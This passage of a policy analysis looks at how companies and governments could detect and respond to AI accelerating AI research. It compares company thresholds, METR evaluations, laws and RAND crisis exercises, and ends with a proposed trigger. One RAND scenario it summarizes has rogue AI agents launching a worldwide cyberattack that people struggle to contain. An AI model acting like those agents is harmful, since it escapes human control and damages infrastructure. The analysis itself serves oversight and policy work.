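| OpenAI, "Critical" level | A generation's improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A superhuman AI research scientist | Halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
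| Google DeepMind | Progress substantially faster than historical rates | Automates the work of any Google team improving AI, at competitive cost | Stronger security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |

OpenAI's pace test has the highest threshold, a fivefold speed-up compared with Anthropic's twofold. Even with the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic, OpenAI would be far below its own threshold. OpenAI also promises the strongest response. A company can more easily promise a strong response at a threshold it expects to reach later, but it may then have less time to carry out the promise.

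OpenAI also has a lower "High" level, for models that help each researcher about as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would. This level mainly requires better security. Because it is defined by how much models help researchers, a company could reach it with hardly any change in the pace of progress.

Google's pace test doesn't specify a numerical threshold. When the company reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, outsiders had no figure to compare with the threshold. A company can adapt an unspecified threshold to new circumstances, but it can also easily decide that any particular result falls short.

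The three companies could therefore reach different conclusions about the same speed-up. If the pace doubled, Anthropic would have met its threshold, OpenAI would not have met its "Critical" level, and Google would have to decide what "substantially" means. A government that relied on company thresholds would hear from the most cautious company first, even if another was moving faster. Requiring all three to report against a shared baseline would solve this and still let each choose its own response.

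### What outside evaluators can do

METR has done several assessments of Anthropic on different terms, and the terms affect how much a reader can learn from each.

| METR's work in 2026 | Evidence | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten business days with the model | Could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved |
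| Review of the August report's section on misalignment, October | The internal risk report alone | Could veto or redact the review |
| Study of research acceleration, November | Extensive internal data and interviews, but no direct use of unreleased models | Could redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |

The September terms are from METR (2026), and the October terms are from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic made no redactions to the October review, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But if a company can veto a review, readers see only the reviews it allowed, so a favorable one is weaker evidence than it would be if the company had to agree to publication in advance. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future, because Anthropic has since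 announced a new arrangement for independent evaluators.

Evaluators can improve a company's reasoning even without formal powers. METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative response. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. It recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators. The August report included some, and one implied the speed-up of 1.97 that made the public wording look too reassuring.

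However, an evaluator cannot make a company act, and it risks losing access if it is too critical. Anthropic's own oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, could help. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so. A standing request from the trust would make reviews routine and less dependent on management's goodwill.

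### What investors can do

Anthropic's clearest statement that it had met its threshold was to investors, because a company that sells shares to the public can be sued for misleading buyers about an important risk. Anthropic was about to sell billions of dollars of shares. Nothing comparable forced it to tell a safety regulator.

Investors who know about the threshold still have little control over the response. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the trust generally elects a majority of the board. Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote either. This protects Anthropic from investors who want it to go faster, but it also leaves worried investors with few options except to sell.

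Investors' first reaction to the slowdown was encouraging. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading on the day of Amodei's essay. One morning's price is weak evidence that investors will accept a slower pace, especially since the measures were mild and the essay also proposed a law that would slow Anthropic's rivals. They might react very differently to a six-month delay.

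### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53 comes closest to covering AI research inside companies. It took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that includes risks from their internal use of AI. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. But the law concerns catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, so a company can comply without reporting how fast its models are improving.

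New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A doubling in the pace of research is not a safety incident, so this reporting requirement would not cover it.

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that companies place on the European market. Companies can comply with the act by following a voluntary code of practice, which calls for a report on each of the riskiest models before its release, including how the company uses the model to develop other models. But a company might use a model in research for months before releasing it, and the act is much less clear about models that stay inside the company.

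Chan and colleagues, in their paper on a possible intelligence explosion, conclude that existing rules either do not adequately cover the use of AI in internal research or do not specify which indicators companies must report. Voluntary reports only partly fill these gaps. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, have published figures on tasks that AI completes, but each chose its own measure and could stop publishing it.

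### Mandatory indicators and the objections to them

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports to officials and outside auditors. The reports would cover three subjects:

- whether progress could accelerate sharply, including how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers;
- whether a sharp acceleration has begun, including the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of improvement in algorithms;
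- whether people remain in control, including who approves wider internal use of a model, how staff oversee it in high-stakes decisions, and what has gone wrong.

The paper also suggests stronger measures, such as outside tests before a company uses a new model internally. Auditors could work inside the companies, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at power plants. The requirements would apply mainly to companies whose AI is among the best at AI research or exceeds some threshold of ability at it. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote the paper with others, so at least some senior people at the companies are willing to discuss such rules.

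The companies' main objection is their need for secrecy, which was also Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence. That need may justify keeping training methods from the public, but it hardly justifies keeping them from an auditor who is legally bound to confidentiality.

A confidential report could still leak. A government database with details of every leading company's research would be an obvious target for spies, and a theft could help rivals catch up. Officials can reduce this risk by collecting only the few ratios they need and leaving the underlying data at the companies, where auditors can inspect it.

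Publishing even a single number showing that a company has doubled its pace might persuade other companies to automate faster or another country to start an emergency program. Secrecy has a similar danger, because rivals who cannot see the number may assume the worst. The risk of encouraging rivals is a better reason to delay publication by a few months than to never measure the speed-up.

Measurement would probably be cheap. METR's study used about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks. Four such studies a year at each of the three leading companies would take about 330 person-weeks, the work of around seven people. The companies' staff would also spend time on it, and few people have the necessary skills, so a shortage of evaluators is likely to be a bigger obstacle than money. Rules that slow down research would have far greater downsides than measurement,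 because they would also delay useful products and medical advances.

Chan and colleagues add that a government could abuse a badly designed rule to slow down every company except one it favors. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make that harder. Companies might also tune their work to the indicators, as they do with benchmarks, which is a reason to let auditors choose some of the tasks.

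### Governments that act without a trigger

In June 2026, the US government showed it could act against an AI company within days, without any published trigger. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A presidential order that month had called for a voluntary system of early government access and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare describes the result as licensing in practice.

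Acting without a trigger lets officials respond to a danger that nobody foresaw and prevents companies from designing a model to fall just below a known line. But outsiders could not tell beforehand which reading would lead to a withdrawal, or afterward whether the 19 days had achieved their purpose. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Companies that fear an unpredictable response also have a reason to tell officials less.

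Withdrawing a model from customers is also the wrong response to a research speed-up, because its developer may still use it to build the next one. To respond to a speed-up, officials would need to know about internal use and have some authority over it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report, which would provide the information but not the authority.

The UK's AI Security Institute has considerable technical expertise but limited power, and it tests models largely by agreement with their developers. When the chair of a parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redacted evidence, the company declined to hand it over. The European Commission can demand documents and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue under the AI Act. But its authority is strongest over models sold in Europe, and a company might respond to strict demands by launching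 elsewhere first.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI give officials considerable control over services offered to the public, but they exempt models that companies develop and use without offering them to the public in China. Oversight of internal research therefore has a gap there too. Chinese officials could presumably get information about this research from companies informally, but other countries would not see it.

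No government can use its powers freely while it worries that a rival will keep developing AI. Amodei's essay concentrates on American law. Lifland objects that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research soon, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the lead. His plan depends on measuring the lead well, since a pause longer than the lead would lose it.

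### What officials did in RAND's exercises

RAND has tested how people in government might react to such signals in its "Day After AGI" exercises. Participants play senior officials who must advise the president during a crisis. RAND ran two of the scenarios a total of ten times.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes the six runs of the first scenario, Two Moonshots. Participants first learned that China had started a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company had passed a performance threshold it said represented AGI, and that the company wanted government support.

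Participants often recommended more investment, looser energy regulation and access to sensitive or classified data for AI companies. Beyond that, they disagreed about how to respond to the news. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in exchange for an understanding with China. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored more aggressive responses, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

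All the participants had the same signpost, so better detection alone would not have produced agreement. They also had no quick way to check whether the company's claim was true or whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. They wanted the government to build that ability and to establish a way of working with AI companies.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, a scenario in which rogue AI agents launch a cyberattack around the world. Participants chose incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself, so they wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. Many thought an effective response might already be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so widely. Participants named rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan written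 before the crisis as priorities.

Ten discussions of invented crises are not enough to predict what a real government would do. They are better evidence of what is missing, because participants in two very different scenarios found they could not quickly establish what had happened. A useful further exercise would give officials an ambiguous reading, such as METR's estimate of 1.9 with most of the supporting evidence removed, and ask them to decide what to do.

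### What a complete trigger would look like

A trigger for the research speed-up could fill most of these gaps if it named a reader, a reading, a deadline and a response. The following numbers are only an illustration:

1. Each quarter, an accredited evaluator estimates the speed-up caused by AI at each leading company, using its internal models and a shared baseline, and reports within 30 days.
2. If the evaluator sees at least a one-in-three chance that the speed-up exceeds 2, the company and a designated government office learn of it within seven days.
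3. Within another 30 days, auditors start work inside the company, and new frontier models must wait 60 days before they can contribute to further research.
4. The measures expire after 90 days unless officials publish their reasons for renewing them.

In the worst case, the pace changes just after a reading and nobody measures it for another 90 days. The response would then begin 157 days after the change, or a little over five months. If the evaluator needed a second reading to be sure, the delay would be about eight months. Both delays are much shorter than the 13 months between the change in Anthropic's pace and METR's public confirmation. But if a fast takeoff left only six months to respond, eight months would still be too long.

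Automatic expiry partly addresses the concern about false alarms and abuse, because officials would have to justify any extension. The fixed response also limits what each side stands to lose. A company would know the consequences of an unfavorable reading in advance, and if all its rivals were subject to the same rule, it would have less reason to dispute whether the number was 1.97 or 2. The rule would not bind Chinese companies, however, so American officials would also have to decide how much of the American lead they were willing to give up.
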